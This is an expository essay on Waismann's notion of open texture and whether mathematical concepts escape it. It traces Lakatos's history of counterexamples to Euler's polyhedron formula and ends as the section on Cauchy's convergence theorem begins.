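# Concept-stretching in mathematics and whether formal definitions escape open texture

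## Open texture and Waismann's exemption for mathematics

A concept has open texture if new cases can always arise in which neither past use of the concept nor the facts of the case determine whether it applies. The Austrian mathematician and philosopher Friedrich Waismann (1896–1959) introduced the idea in a 1945 paper, "Verifiability". He held that most empirical concepts, such as *cat* and *gold*, have open texture, but that the concepts of logic and mathematics do not. In his view, mathematical concepts are closed because their rules settle every possible case in advance.

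The history of mathematics gives some reason to doubt this. Mathematicians have more than once had to argue about whether a familiar concept covers an object that fits it in some respects and not in others. The philosopher Imre Lakatos showed this for the polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. He used the word concept-stretching for widening a concept to cover objects that nobody had in mind when stating a theorem about it. A common answer is that concepts stretch only while they are informal, and that the stretching ends once somebody defines the concept in a fixed logical language with explicit axioms and rules of inference. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. The same question comes up wherever people rely on formal definitions, including in computer-checked proofs, cryptography and attempts to define exactly what it would mean for an AI system to cause harm or to deceive.

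### Waismann's examples

Waismann had been a member of the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick, and had spent years on a book meant to set out Ludwig Wittgenstein's ideas. He left for Britain in the late 1930s and taught at Oxford from 1939. "Verifiability" attacks the doctrine, which has roots in the Circle, that one can translate any statement about a material object, without loss, into statements about what somebody would see, hear and feel. If so, a finite number of observations might conclusively verify the original statement.

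In Waismann's counterexample, which Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, somebody says that there is a cat next door. A visitor opens the door, sees the animal, pats it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or it dies and comes back to life under conditions in which no ordinary cat would. As Imocrante and Zanetti (2020) read the passage in *Why Open Texture?*, Waismann thought there was no correct answer to whether the animal was a cat, because nobody had ever given the word a use for such a creature. He therefore accepted neither the answer that some cats have remarkable properties nobody knew about nor the answer that the thing never was a cat. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, collects other cases from the same essay, including a friend who vanishes as one walks up to shake hands and reappears seconds later, and a being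 that looks, talks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall.

Gold is the harder example because chemists can define it so exactly. Waismann took the definition of gold by its spectrum, the pattern of lines in the light it emits, and imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. He granted that such things do not happen, but it was enough for him that they might, because a definition limits a concept only in the directions somebody has thought of. For instance, it may separate gold from alloys that resemble it.

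Many philosophers would now disagree with Waismann. Following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, they treat *gold* as a natural-kind term, a word for whatever underlying nature the samples share, which science has to discover. Gold is then the element with atomic number 79, and the strange radiation is a surprising fact about it. Shapiro and Roberts do not reject this view, but they argue that it has limits. The boundary of such a term is sharp only in worlds whose basic workings resemble ours. It is also unclear what makes a word a natural-kind term, and classification depends on purpose. A cook, for example, groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist groups them with oranges. If the natural-kind view is right, mathematics and logic are not the only fields with closed concepts, and the contrast Waismann drew is less stark than he thought.

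Waismann's cases are bizarre, but open texture also affects ordinary words such as *mother*, an example Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and, with familiar exceptions such as adoption, brought it up. Reproductive technology separated the first two roles, and it became pointless to ask which woman was the real mother, because nothing in the earlier use of the word decided it. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that in many examples, though not necessarily all, the use of a word rests on a presupposition, and its open texture shows when that presupposition fails. Speakers can usually repair the problem easily by deciding the new cases one way or the other, letting the word carry two senses, or coining new terms such as *gestational mother*, but none of these repairs guarantees that the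 word's use will already be settled for the next unexpected case.

### Why it is not vagueness

A word is vague when it has known borderline cases. Everybody who uses the word *bald* knows that some men, such as those with a few hairs left, are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Waismann's own examples were *heap* and *pink*. He distinguished vagueness from open texture by saying that "vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot". Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the remedy with *tall*. If people agree to call a man tall just when his height is at least 1.835 meters, the word no longer has borderline cases.

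An equally exact rule for *bald*, such as a maximum number of hairs, would classify everyone on record but not a person with two heads, one of them hairless, a case that Imocrante and Zanetti borrow from the philosopher Fenner Tanswell. The difficulty has nothing to do with the number of hairs. This is why Waismann could describe open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) explains that the possibility of vagueness is not a kind of vagueness, just as the possibility of error is not a kind of error. Removing one vague region does not remove the possibility of others.

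In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into legal theory in 1961, asking whether a rule that bans vehicles from a park covers bicycles and roller skates. Zeifert argues that Hart's cases and Waismann's lie on one scale, from the unforeseen but predictable to the wholly unforeseeable, and that any line between them is arbitrary. The distinction is still useful, because someone drafting the rule in 1961 could have listed roller skates, an obvious doubtful case, but could not have foreseen the hoverboard.

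### Three ways of defining it

Waismann never gave a strict definition, and philosophers have since offered several that do not agree. The cat brings out the differences.

In his 2006 book on vagueness, Stewart Shapiro counts a concept as open-textured if there are cases in which a competent, rational speaker may acceptably say either that it applies or that it does not. Suppose a row of catlike animals runs from an ordinary tabby to one the size of a house, each slightly larger than the one before. For some animals in the row, speakers may either apply the word "cat" or withhold it without misusing it. But a speaker's earlier verdicts limit later ones. In an example of Shapiro's that Imocrante and Zanetti report, 2,000 colored cards run from clearly green to clearly yellow, and neighboring cards look the same. Anyone who has called card 1,025 green must also call card 1,026 green or retract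 the earlier verdict. On this definition, open texture is closely related to vagueness, and a ruling on the maximum size of a cat would settle the unclear cases in the row.

Tanswell objected in 2018 that this misses Waismann's interest, which was in new cases rather than latitude over old ones. For Tanswell, a concept has open texture if there are always possible objects outside its standard domain for which there is no fact of the matter about whether it applies. Shapiro and Roberts define the term in nearly the same way: such an object is possible, and neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine the answer. Even if speakers have ruled on every cat in the row, the cat that returns from the dead remains undecided, because no ruling about size bears on it. Shapiro now starts from this definition, but Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening,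 and set theories*, concedes that the wording may not exclude ordinary borderline cases, at least on some theories of vagueness. He distinguishes cases of open texture by the fact that they typically come "out of the blue".

John Horty's 2020 definition says that a concept is open-textured if, for any object and any description that entitles someone to apply the concept to it, one can always add details so that the description no longer does so. The visitor called the animal a cat because it looked, moved and purred like one. If we add that it runs on a battery, or that by evening it had outgrown the house, those grounds no longer support calling it a cat, even though the first description was true. Logicians call such reasons defeasible. Horty's definition fits Waismann's story closely, since the story involves only one animal and the trouble comes from learning more about it.

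The three senses of open texture differ in how much a mathematician must do to escape it. In the sense of Shapiro's 2006 book, ruling on the known hard cases is enough. In the sense used by Tanswell and by Shapiro and Roberts, escape requires a rule that covers every possible object, including those nobody has thought of. In Horty's sense, it requires descriptions that no further detail can overturn. Waismann believed that mathematics has such descriptions, and he based its exemption on them.

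### The completeness of a triangle

As Ogleznev sets out the reasoning, verification of an empirical statement is incomplete because the definitions of its terms are incomplete, and those definitions are incomplete because empirical description is. Waismann illustrated the incompleteness of description with his right hand. He could report its size, shape and color, its tissue, the chemistry of its bones and its cells, but he would never finish, since it is always logically possible to add something. He wrote that every description "stretches, as it were, into a horizon of open possibilities". Any fact not yet described might make people hesitate over a word they had applied with confidence.

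Waismann said that the lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely, because any further statement about the triangle either follows from them or contradicts them. For example, if the sides are 3, 4 and 5, the law of cosines gives the cosine of the angle between the two shorter sides as (3² + 4² − 5²) / (2 · 3 · 4) = 0, so the angle is a right angle. The area is then half of 3 times 4, so a report that it is 6 adds nothing to the description and a report that it is 7 contradicts it. The lengths do not fix where in the plane the triangle lies, so strictly the claim applies only to properties that all congruent triangles share. A triangle drawn in ink has further properties, such as the chemistry of the ink, but these are properties of the drawing rather than of the mathematical triangle.

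If everything true of an object follows from its description, no later discovery can show that we were wrong to apply a concept to it based on that description, so a case like the gigantic cat cannot arise. The following year, in "The Many-Level-Structure of Language", Waismann wrote without qualification that open texture is "absent in logical and mathematical concepts". He also suggested that the difference between open and closed texture may have something to do with the difference between empirical knowledge and knowledge that does not depend on experience.

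The argument is weak on its empirical side. Imocrante and Zanetti ask why empirical descriptions should be incomplete in a way that damages definitions. If the reason is that the words in any description themselves have open texture, the explanation is circular. They find two other suggestions in Waismann and think neither is satisfactory. The first is that every empirical definition carries a tacit clause, "provided that nothing disturbing happens", which nobody can spell out. But the only reason for this seems to be that the words one would use also have open texture. The second appeals to quantum indeterminacy, which at best affects concepts of the things that quantum physics describes, and it is hard to see how it would affect all empirical concepts.

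One can avoid the circle by saying that empirical objects have more properties than anyone can list. But that alone does not show that the concept *hand* is incomplete, since most facts about a hand, such as its exact number of cells, have no bearing on whether it is a hand. Waismann also needs the claim that some relevant surprise is always possible. His evidence for this is his examples, which are persuasive but do not prove a general claim.

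The same step is missing on the mathematical side, where it matters more for the exemption. The lengths of its three sides completely describe a particular triangle. But the concept *triangle* is closed only if it also determines whether every other figure is a triangle, including figures of kinds nobody has yet considered. A complete description of the familiar figures does not guarantee this.

### Goldbach's conjecture and the limits of knowledge

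It may seem odd to call mathematical concepts closed when mathematicians cannot say whether some simple statements about whole numbers are true. Waismann considered Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. In 1945 nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture, and checking every even number cannot settle it, because there are infinitely many.

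As Ogleznev reports the argument, this shows only that the verification is incomplete, not that the definitions are. The rule for generating the natural numbers, which is to start with 1 and keep adding 1, leaves no doubt about what belongs among them. A finite calculation settles whether any given number is even, prime, or the sum of two primes. Nobody who understands these words will be at a loss about what to call a number, however large it is. The visitor with the cat, by contrast, may know everything about the animal and still have no answer as to whether it is a cat.

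The Goldbach example separates what a word means from what somebody can know, but Waismann runs the two together elsewhere. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticizes him for failing to distinguish satisfactorily between these semantic and epistemic points. Ben-Yami traces the idea of open texture to Wittgenstein's writings and prefers Wittgenstein's handling of it. The passage about the cat supports the criticism. Waismann begins by asking whether the visitor can be absolutely certain, which is a question about knowledge, and ends by asking what he should say, which is a question about meaning. A skeptic could raise the first question even if *cat* had perfectly sharp boundaries.

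The exemption survives this criticism if we state it in semantic terms, as Shapiro and Roberts do when they advise readers not to lean on Waismann's talk of verification. A concept is then closed if its rules determine an answer in every possible case, whether or not anybody can work the answer out. Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions draw boundaries, whereas people also draw them by how they go on using a word. This is a bigger problem for the exemption, because if he is right, one cannot tell how open a concept is just from its definition or lack of one. That applies to mathematics before rigorous definitions, when people had counted and measured for centuries with little more than a settled practice to guide them.

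### Triangles in curved space

Shapiro tests the concept of a triangle as Waismann tested the concept of gold, by looking for a case outside its usual setting. He asks what we should say about three-sided figures in a non-Euclidean space, particularly one whose curvature varies from place to place, where it is unclear what counts as a straight line.

The surface of the Earth, treated as a perfect sphere, is a simple example. Suppose a path runs from the North Pole straight down to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and straight back to the pole. It has three sides of about 10,000 kilometers each and a right angle at every corner. A flat triangle with the same sides has angles of 60 degrees. So the three lengths do not determine the angles unless the curvature of the surface is also specified. On an egg, whose curvature varies, specifying the surface is still not enough,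 because triangles with the same three side lengths can have different angles in different places.

The phrase "straight line" has the same problem. On a flat plane, a straight line never turns aside and is also the shortest route between any two of its points. On a sphere, a path can have the first feature without the second. A traveler who goes from London to Paris the long way round, along the great circle through both cities, never turns aside but travels much farther than necessary. School geometry doesn't settle whether a figure with such a side is a triangle, just as the old use of *mother* didn't settle whether an egg donor was one. In both cases, two features had always gone together, and the use of the word depended on both.

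Shapiro himself offers the natural reply, which is to replace "triangle" with "Euclidean triangle". Once the concept is explicitly restricted to flat space, it is much harder to think of a figure that it leaves undecided. Shapiro is right to word this cautiously, because failing to imagine a difficult case is weak evidence that there is none. Waismann failed to mention curved figures in an essay about unforeseen cases, although he knew the non-Euclidean geometries well and lectured on their axioms.

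Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that a mathematical definition proved corrigible in light of new cases, since the word "Euclidean" became necessary only after mathematicians had developed other geometries. Waismann himself treated corrigibility as the mark of an open concept. He can still claim that the corrected definition of a triangle will hold. If we add to the definition of gold that it must not emit the new radiation, the next peculiarity will be as troublesome as the last, whereas it is at least plausible that a definition of a triangle that specifies a Euclidean plane will need no further correction. This claim is weaker than the 1946 statement because it applies only to concepts that somebody has already made exact, while the earlier statement covers all mathematical concepts.

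Waismann had drawn a similar distinction in his earlier work on the foundations of arithmetic. In a passage that Imocrante and Zanetti quote, he calls *cardinal number*, *integer* and *rational number* sharply defined, because each is defined by a calculus, a system of rules for operating with signs. *Number* in general, by contrast, stands for a family of concepts. It covers these systems and whatever else is somehow similar to them, and he deliberately left the kind of similarity unspecified. Mathematicians have kept extending the word, to negative, irrational and imaginary numbers among others, and no calculus determined in advance which extensions to accept. Ogleznev notes that the evidence for the exemption is narrow, since Waismann argues chiefly from the natural numbers and does not say directly whether, for example, infinite decimals are also closed.

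### What axioms leave out

Waismann's Oxford lectures on the philosophy of mathematics, published only in 1982, add a further complication. According to Schroeder and Tomany's *Friedrich Waismann's Philosophy of Mathematics* (2019), he distinguishes in the lectures between a concept's formal and material properties. Axioms fix the formal properties, which together make up what he calls the concept's structure. The material properties come from a particular interpretation, and he thought a mathematical concept has its full meaning only when people also use it outside mathematics.

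Geometry illustrates Waismann's point. Modern geometry defines "point" and "straight line" only implicitly, through the axioms in which the words occur. One axiom says that any two points lie on exactly one line. This is true of marks and strokes on paper, but it is also true of three people and the three two-person committees they can form, if "point" means person and "line" means committee, because any two of the people sit together on exactly one committee. Adding axioms excludes more readings, but in general a range remains. To arrive at the straight line that surveyors and physicists use, somebody has to choose among them. Waismann's example is to let "straight line" mean the path of a light ray.

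He treated the word *equal* in the same way. Equal lengths and equal stretches of time obey the same formal rules; for instance, two things equal to a third are equal to each other. But nobody can find out from those rules alone whether this minute is as long as the last one. That requires a criterion from outside the rules, such as a clock. Schroeder and Tomany trace the general view to Wittgenstein, who came to think that a calculus without application in empirical descriptions and calculations is more like a game than like mathematics.

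This has a consequence that Waismann's 1946 exemption for mathematics does not allow for. *Path of a light ray* is an empirical concept and therefore, by his own account, very probably an open one. If physicists found that red light and blue light take slightly different routes between the same two points in empty space, they would have to decide which route to call straight, and the earlier use of the phrase would not settle the question. So far as the full meaning of *straight line* includes its use in physics, the concept is as open as *gold*. Only the structure escapes open texture, because the axioms do not mention light and would stand unchanged.

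## Lakatos's history of the polyhedron

Axioms of the kind Waismann had in mind came late in the history of geometry. Euclid defined the cube, the pyramid and the prism, and sometimes used the general word *polyhedron* without defining it. Geometers began to argue seriously about a definition in the nineteenth century, when several solids turned out to violate a famous theorem. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, tells the story as a conversation between a teacher and a class of very learned pupils, and gives the real history, with names and dates, in the footnotes. He had left Hungary for Cambridge in 1956. According to Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, the mathematician George Pólya suggested the case to him as a subject for his doctoral thesis.

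### Euler's conjecture and Cauchy's proof

In 1750 the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler wanted to classify solids with flat faces. The number of sides is enough to classify polygons, but the number of faces is not enough for solids, since a cube and a pyramid on a pentagonal base both have six. Euler therefore also counted the vertices and the edges, for which he had to find a new Latin term. With V vertices, E edges and F faces, every solid he tried satisfied

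V − E + F = 2.

The cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 and the pentagonal pyramid 6 − 10 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians now call V − E + F the Euler characteristic. Around 1639, René Descartes stated that the faces of a polyhedron have 2F + 2V − 4 angles in total, and that they have twice as many angles as the solid has edges. Together these statements imply that V − E + F = 2, but he did not combine them. Euler at first admitted that he had no strict proof of the formula, and he proposed one the following year.

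The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a different proof in 1811, and many of his successors thought it put the theorem beyond doubt. In Lakatos's account, the proof has three steps.

1. Flatten the surface. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow, with a skin of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a board. A cube becomes a small square inside a large one, with four lines joining their corners. It has lost one face and nothing else, so the count is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
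2. Triangulate it. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so V − E + F stays the same. The five remaining faces of the cube need one diagonal each, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, and in both cases V − E + F stays the same. The cube requires nine removals, four that cost one edge and five that cost two edges and a vertex. They leave a single triangle, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

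The steps after the flattening did not change the total, so it must have been 1 for the flat network, and putting back the missing face makes it 2. The rubber is a later improvement, because Cauchy himself pictured a rigid surface.

The pupils quickly find a fault in the removal step. Someone who takes a triangle out of the middle of the network removes a face without removing any edge or vertex. The teacher replies that one should remove only triangles on the boundary. But with an unlucky choice of boundary triangles, the eighth removal from the cube's network takes away two edges and no vertex, leaving two separate triangles, for which V − E + F = 2. The proof works only if a safe order of removal always exists. Cauchy took this for granted, and H. Reichardt first proposed a proof of it in 1941. Lakatos calls such cases local counterexamples because they refute a step of the proof but not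 the conjecture, which still holds for the cube. A global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself.

### Solids that break the formula

Mathematicians found several global counterexamples. The table gives the count for each and the part of the proof that it breaks.

| Solid | V − E + F | Who reported it | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic cavity | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | Flattening |
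| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | Flattening |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Hessel, 1832 | Flattening |
| Star polyhedron with pentagram faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | Poinsot, 1809 | Flattening |
| Crested cube | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | Triangulating |
| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | Pólya, 1954 | An unstated assumption that edges end in vertices |

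The cube with a cavity has two cubic surfaces, one inside the other, so it has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube. Removing a face from one surface leaves the other closed, and a closed surface cannot be flattened. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, which included translucent crystals with opaque crystals visible inside them. Twenty years later the German scientist Friedrich Hessel rediscovered this exception to Euler's formula from similar specimens, cubes of lead sulfide enclosed in calcium fluoride.

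The picture frame consists of four bars that meet in diagonal joints. Each bar has four faces and four long edges, and each joint adds four vertices and four edges, for a total of 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces. If one face is removed, the remaining surface still runs around the hole in the middle and cannot lie flat. Cauchy's method can flatten only surfaces that could be inflated into a ball, and a picture frame inflates into a ring, like the inner tube of a tire.

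A tetrahedron is a pyramid with four triangular faces. Two tetrahedra that share an edge also share the two vertices at its ends, so together they have 6 vertices, 11 edges and 8 faces. Removing a face opens one tetrahedron but leaves the other closed, and the pair cannot be flattened without splitting the common edge in two. Hessel also described a pair that share only a vertex, for which 7 − 12 + 8 = 3.

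The star polyhedron, which Johannes Kepler drew in 1619 and called the urchin, looks like a ball covered in spikes. Its faces are 12 pentagrams, five-pointed stars drawn with five straight strokes. Each pentagram has five edges, and each edge belongs to two pentagrams, so there are 30 edges. The 12 vertices are the tips of the spikes. The points where the strokes cross do not count as vertices, and the faces pass through one another inside the solid.

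The crested cube is a large cube with a small one standing in the middle of its top face, which leaves the top face as a square ring. If we cut out the bottom face, the rest does lie flat, but the first line drawn across the ring adds an edge without dividing the face, so triangulating changes V − E + F. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus overlooked the same problem when he wrote in a popular book that if one divides the globe into countries, then V + F = E + 2 whatever the political situation. Lakatos points out that San Marino is a counterexample, because it lies wholly inside Italy and turns Italy into a ring.

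The cylinder has three faces (two discs and a curved side), two circular edges and no vertices. It is the strangest case, and it becomes important only after someone has repaired the theorem to handle the others.

### Redefining the polyhedron

One response to a counterexample is to give up. As soon as the cube with a cavity appears, a pupil demands that the class scrap both the conjecture and the proof. Lakatos calls this the method of surrender and names no historical mathematician who used it. It is hard to recommend, because it throws away an argument that explains why the formula holds for cubes, pyramids and many other solids.

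The opposite response, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, is to keep the theorem and deny that the troublesome object is a polyhedron. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières did this most persistently, arguing in 1890 that a cube with a cavity is really two polyhedra. In the dialogue, a pupil called Delta responds this way, producing a new definition after each counterexample. Most of these definitions have a historical source.

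| Definition | Source | Solid it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces | Legendre, 1794 | None of those above, if one counts pentagrams as polygons and the faces of a cylinder as polygonal |
| A polyhedron is a surface consisting of a system of polygons | De Jonquières, 1890 | Cube with a cavity, because it has two surfaces |
| In addition, exactly two polygons meet at every edge, and one can travel from any polygon to any other without crossing an edge at a vertex | Möbius, 1865 | Tetrahedra sharing an edge or a vertex |
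| A polyhedron is a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2 | Baltzer, 1860 | All of them |
| A polygon is a system of edges in which exactly two edges meet at each vertex and edges have no other points in common | One side of an old dispute | Star polyhedron |
| Through any point in space there is at least one plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon | De Jonquières, 1890 | Picture frame |
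| An edge has two vertices | Pólya, 1954, who asks that edges end in corners | Cylinder |

A pupil jokingly offers Delta a "perfect" definition of *polyhedron* that includes Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which would end the dispute and leave nothing to investigate. The German mathematician Richard Baltzer, however, had seriously suggested finding another name for solids that violate the formula, and Ludwig Schläfli, who accepted other star polyhedra, rejected Kepler's urchin because it does not satisfy it. If the formula is part of the definition, it holds for every polyhedron, but examining solids can no longer test it.

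The other definitions are less openly circular but still makeshift. The clause about planes rules out the picture frame because every plane through a point in the middle of the hole cuts the frame in two separate pieces. It also rules out some solids with deep dents that satisfy Euler's formula, and Lakatos wonders whether de Jonquières noticed this.

The dispute over pentagrams shows how little help the earlier use of a word can be, since each side could appeal to something that had always been true of polygons. Delta says that the edges of a polygon must not cross. An opponent answers that they no longer meet if one of them is lifted slightly off the page. Delta asks what the area of a pentagram could be, and the opponent can answer this too, because mathematicians had already extended the concept of area to such figures by counting some regions more than once. Poinsot, who defended star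 polygons in 1809, argued from algebra. The equation for the side of a regular heptagon inscribed in a circle also has the sides of two seven-pointed stars as solutions, and it gives no reason to treat the three figures differently.

Shapiro takes the history as evidence that *polyhedron* once had open texture. Mathematicians agreed that a polyhedron must have flat polygons for faces, but nobody had worked out what else was required, so earlier use did not settle whether a picture frame was one. The case is less clear than Waismann's cat, because there was a written definition that, taken literally, did settle the question. Legendre had applied the name to "any solid bounded by planes or plane faces", and a picture frame is such a solid. Some of those who wanted to keep the theorem gave up the definition, or said that it had never been meant literally. So a definition in ordinary mathematical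 prose can settle a case when taken literally while the people who use the word still disagree. This leaves open whether the mathematicians who rejected the literal definition were correcting the old concept or replacing it.

### Listing exceptions and looking for hidden edges

Another group of mathematicians accepted the strange solids as polyhedra and restricted the theorem, which Lakatos calls exception-barring. Lhuilier listed three kinds of exception: solids with cavities, with tunnels, and with what he called inner polygons, such as the outline of the small cube on the top of the large one. He and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, seem to have been sure that the list was complete. But collecting exceptions gives no reason to think that none remain, and the list omitted the tetrahedra that share an edge, which Hessel noticed twenty years later, and the star polyhedron.

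A safer method is to restrict the theorem to a class of solids where no exception seems likely. The usual choice was convex solids, whose surface a straight line can cross no more than twice. Legendre defined polyhedra much more broadly, then limited the theorem to convex ones in a note in small print. But the formula also holds for many solids that aren't convex. If one vertex of an octahedron is pushed inward, the solid is no longer convex, but the count of vertices, edges and faces is still 6 − 12 + 8 = 2. The restriction also doesn't explain why the formula fails for other solids, because it can be made without examining the proof.

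The third way to save the formula was to count the polyhedron's parts differently. Lakatos calls this monster-adjustment and credits the German Ludwig Matthiessen with using it most consistently. In 1863 Matthiessen argued that apparent exceptions have hidden edges and faces, and that the formula holds once we count them. On the crested cube, two hidden edges divide the ring-shaped face into two ordinary ones, so the count becomes 16 − 26 + 12 = 2. De Jonquières treated the urchin similarly. He counted its faces as 60 triangles, five on each spike, instead of 12 pentagrams. This gives 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

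The method is weak because the arithmetic is correct on both readings. If an object satisfies the formula on one reading and violates it on another, somebody has to explain why only the favorable reading counts. People changed their minds in both directions. Poinsot reported in 1809 that the urchin violates Euler's formula, but in 1858 he stated that the formula holds for every polyhedron, including star polyhedra, without mentioning his earlier result. J. C. Becker went the other way between 1869 and 1874, coming to see star-shaped faces where he had previously seen only triangles.

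### Writing the hidden assumption into the theorem

Lakatos recommends lemma-incorporation, which treats a counterexample as information about the proof. The mathematician finds the step that fails for the solid, states exactly what that step requires, and adds this requirement to the theorem as a condition.

For example, the picture frame fails at the flattening step. The teacher therefore calls a polyhedron *simple* if the rest of it can be stretched flat after a face is removed, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. This condition also excludes the cube with a cavity, the joined tetrahedra and the urchin. The crested cube is simple and still violates the formula, but it fails at the triangulating step, which requires every diagonal drawn across a face to cut that face in two. The teacher calls faces that meet this requirement *simply connected*. The theorem is now that V −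 E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with simply connected faces. Unlike the restriction to convex solids, it allows dents, and each of its conditions is there because a step of the proof would fail without it.

The cylinder then returns as a counterexample. If we remove the bottom disc, we can stretch the rest flat, so the cylinder is simple. It has no vertices and therefore no diagonals, so it is trivially true that every diagonal cuts its face in two. The cylinder meets both conditions as stated, but its count is 1. A pupil protests that the condition obviously meant that a face has diagonals. The critic answers that nobody had thought of this before the cylinder came up. The class ends up with a theorem about simple objects with simply connected faces whose edges end in vertices. The lack of vertices does matter here, because if we put a vertex on each circle and draw a straight edge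 between them down the side, the count becomes 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

Almost any condition that excludes the cylinder would have saved the theorem, even a requirement that a polyhedron have at least 17 edges, which would also exclude the cube. Lemma-incorporation improves on monster-barring only if the added condition comes from the proof. In simple cases there is little doubt whether it does, but the pupils never agree on a general test.

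The new theorem is also wider than the old one in some respects. Flattening and triangulating do not require straight edges or flat faces, so the proof also works for a globe with a map drawn on it, as long as no country or sea forms a ring. August Crelle noticed in the 1820s that the faces could be curved, and several others noticed in the 1860s that the edges could be too. Nobody who thought of polyhedra as crystal-like solids would have counted a globe among them, so this is also concept-stretching, but it is guided by what the proof requires.

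According to Lakatos, writers who spoke of several proofs of Euler's theorem overlooked that the proofs established different things. In Gergonne's proof, the reader looks into the solid through a transparent face and counts what is visible, so the proof covers only solids in which some face gives a view of the whole interior. Legendre projected the surface from an interior point onto a sphere, which requires a point from which no part of the surface hides another. None of these proofs covers a second star polyhedron of Kepler's, the great stellated dodecahedron, although its count is 20 − 30 + 12 = 2.

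Kappa, the skeptic in the class, doubts that any of the amended theorems is safe. He says that the tetrahedra with a common edge are simple, because he can flatten them if stretching includes opening up the shared edge. His opponent replies that stretching must be a one-to-one mapping that is continuous in both directions, so it may not turn one point into two. This answers the objection only by adding another definition, which Kappa says resembles Delta's. The word *polyhedron* no longer appears in the theorem, and the class is now arguing about the words that replaced it.

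### A formula that covers the exceptions

Lhuilier did more than list exceptions. He also looked for a formula that would predict their counts. In a form that fits the examples above, it is

V − E + F = 2(C − T + 1) + P,

where C is the number of cavities, T the number of tunnels and P the number of inner polygons. With no cavities, tunnels or inner polygons, the right side is 2 and we have Euler's formula. The cube with a cavity has C = 1 and gives 4. The picture frame has T = 1 and gives 0. The crested cube has P = 1 and gives 3.

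The formula also explains a solid that had puzzled both Lhuilier and Hessel. A cube with a square tunnel drilled from the front face to the back has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces (four sides, four tunnel walls and two square rings), and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. It satisfies Euler's formula although it has a tunnel, which should break the flattening step, and ring-shaped faces, which should break the triangulating step. In Lhuilier's formula T = 1 and P = 2, so the right side is 2(0 − 1 + 1) + 2 = 2. The tunnel lowers the total by 2 and the two ring-shaped faces raise it by 2. A flat picture frame with diagonal lines across the corners of its front and back can be the same block of wood. Erasing those eight lines removes eight edges and six faces, which raises V − E + F from 0 to 2.

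A cavity adds a complete closed surface, which contributes 2. A ring-shaped face adds 1 because it lacks an edge. If we draw a line across the ring from its inner boundary to its outer one, E goes up by 1 and F does not change, which brings the total back to what it would be without the ring. Reinhold Hoppe explained the effect of a tunnel in 1879 by imagining a solid of soft clay. If we slice through the picture frame at one of its corner joints, it stays in one piece but no longer has a tunnel. The cut doubles the four vertices and four edges around the joint and exposes two new faces, so the total becomes 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. Each tunnel therefore lowers the total by 2. We can also build the frame by gluing two ordinary blocks together in two places. Separately the blocks have a total of 4, and gluing them removes four faces, which leaves 0.

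Even so, Lhuilier's terms were not precise enough. If a tunnel branches like the letter Y and has three mouths, it is unclear whether to count it as one tunnel, two or three. Two inner polygons that share an edge make only one hole in the face around them, but Lhuilier's rule counts them as two. Johann Listing made objections of this kind in 1861. Later mathematicians counted how many cuts a solid allows before it falls apart, instead of counting tunnels by eye. A solid with a Y-shaped tunnel allows two cuts, so the tunnel counts as two. Lakatos notes that Hoppe kept the word *tunnel* for this new quantity.

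The formula still does not cover the joined tetrahedra or the cylinder. Hoppe dealt with the tetrahedra by counting the shared edge and its vertices twice, which in effect treats the pair as two separate solids and is another case of monster-adjustment. Arthur Cayley and Listing took edges without vertices, like those of the cylinder, seriously in 1861. Both concluded that they needed a new theory, and Listing's became part of the early history of topology. Some of the pupils think that extending the formula to every exception is a waste of time, and propose stopping at the tunnels. They have no rule for where to stop and rely on their judgment of which exceptions are interesting. Currie finds this unsatisfactory because, without a rule, somebody could insist on counting the faces and edges of a continuous function. He doubts that a general criterion exists.

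### Uniform convergence

Lakatos did not think that the pattern was peculiar to solids. His other main example, as Currie summarizes it, comes from the theory of functions. In the 1820s Cauchy announced, with a proof, that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is also continuous. Roughly speaking, a function is continuous if its graph has no breaks. The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed to the series

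sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

The sum of any finite number of these terms is a continuous curve. But the infinite sum rises in a straight line until φ reaches 180 degrees and then drops suddenly, so it is not continuous.

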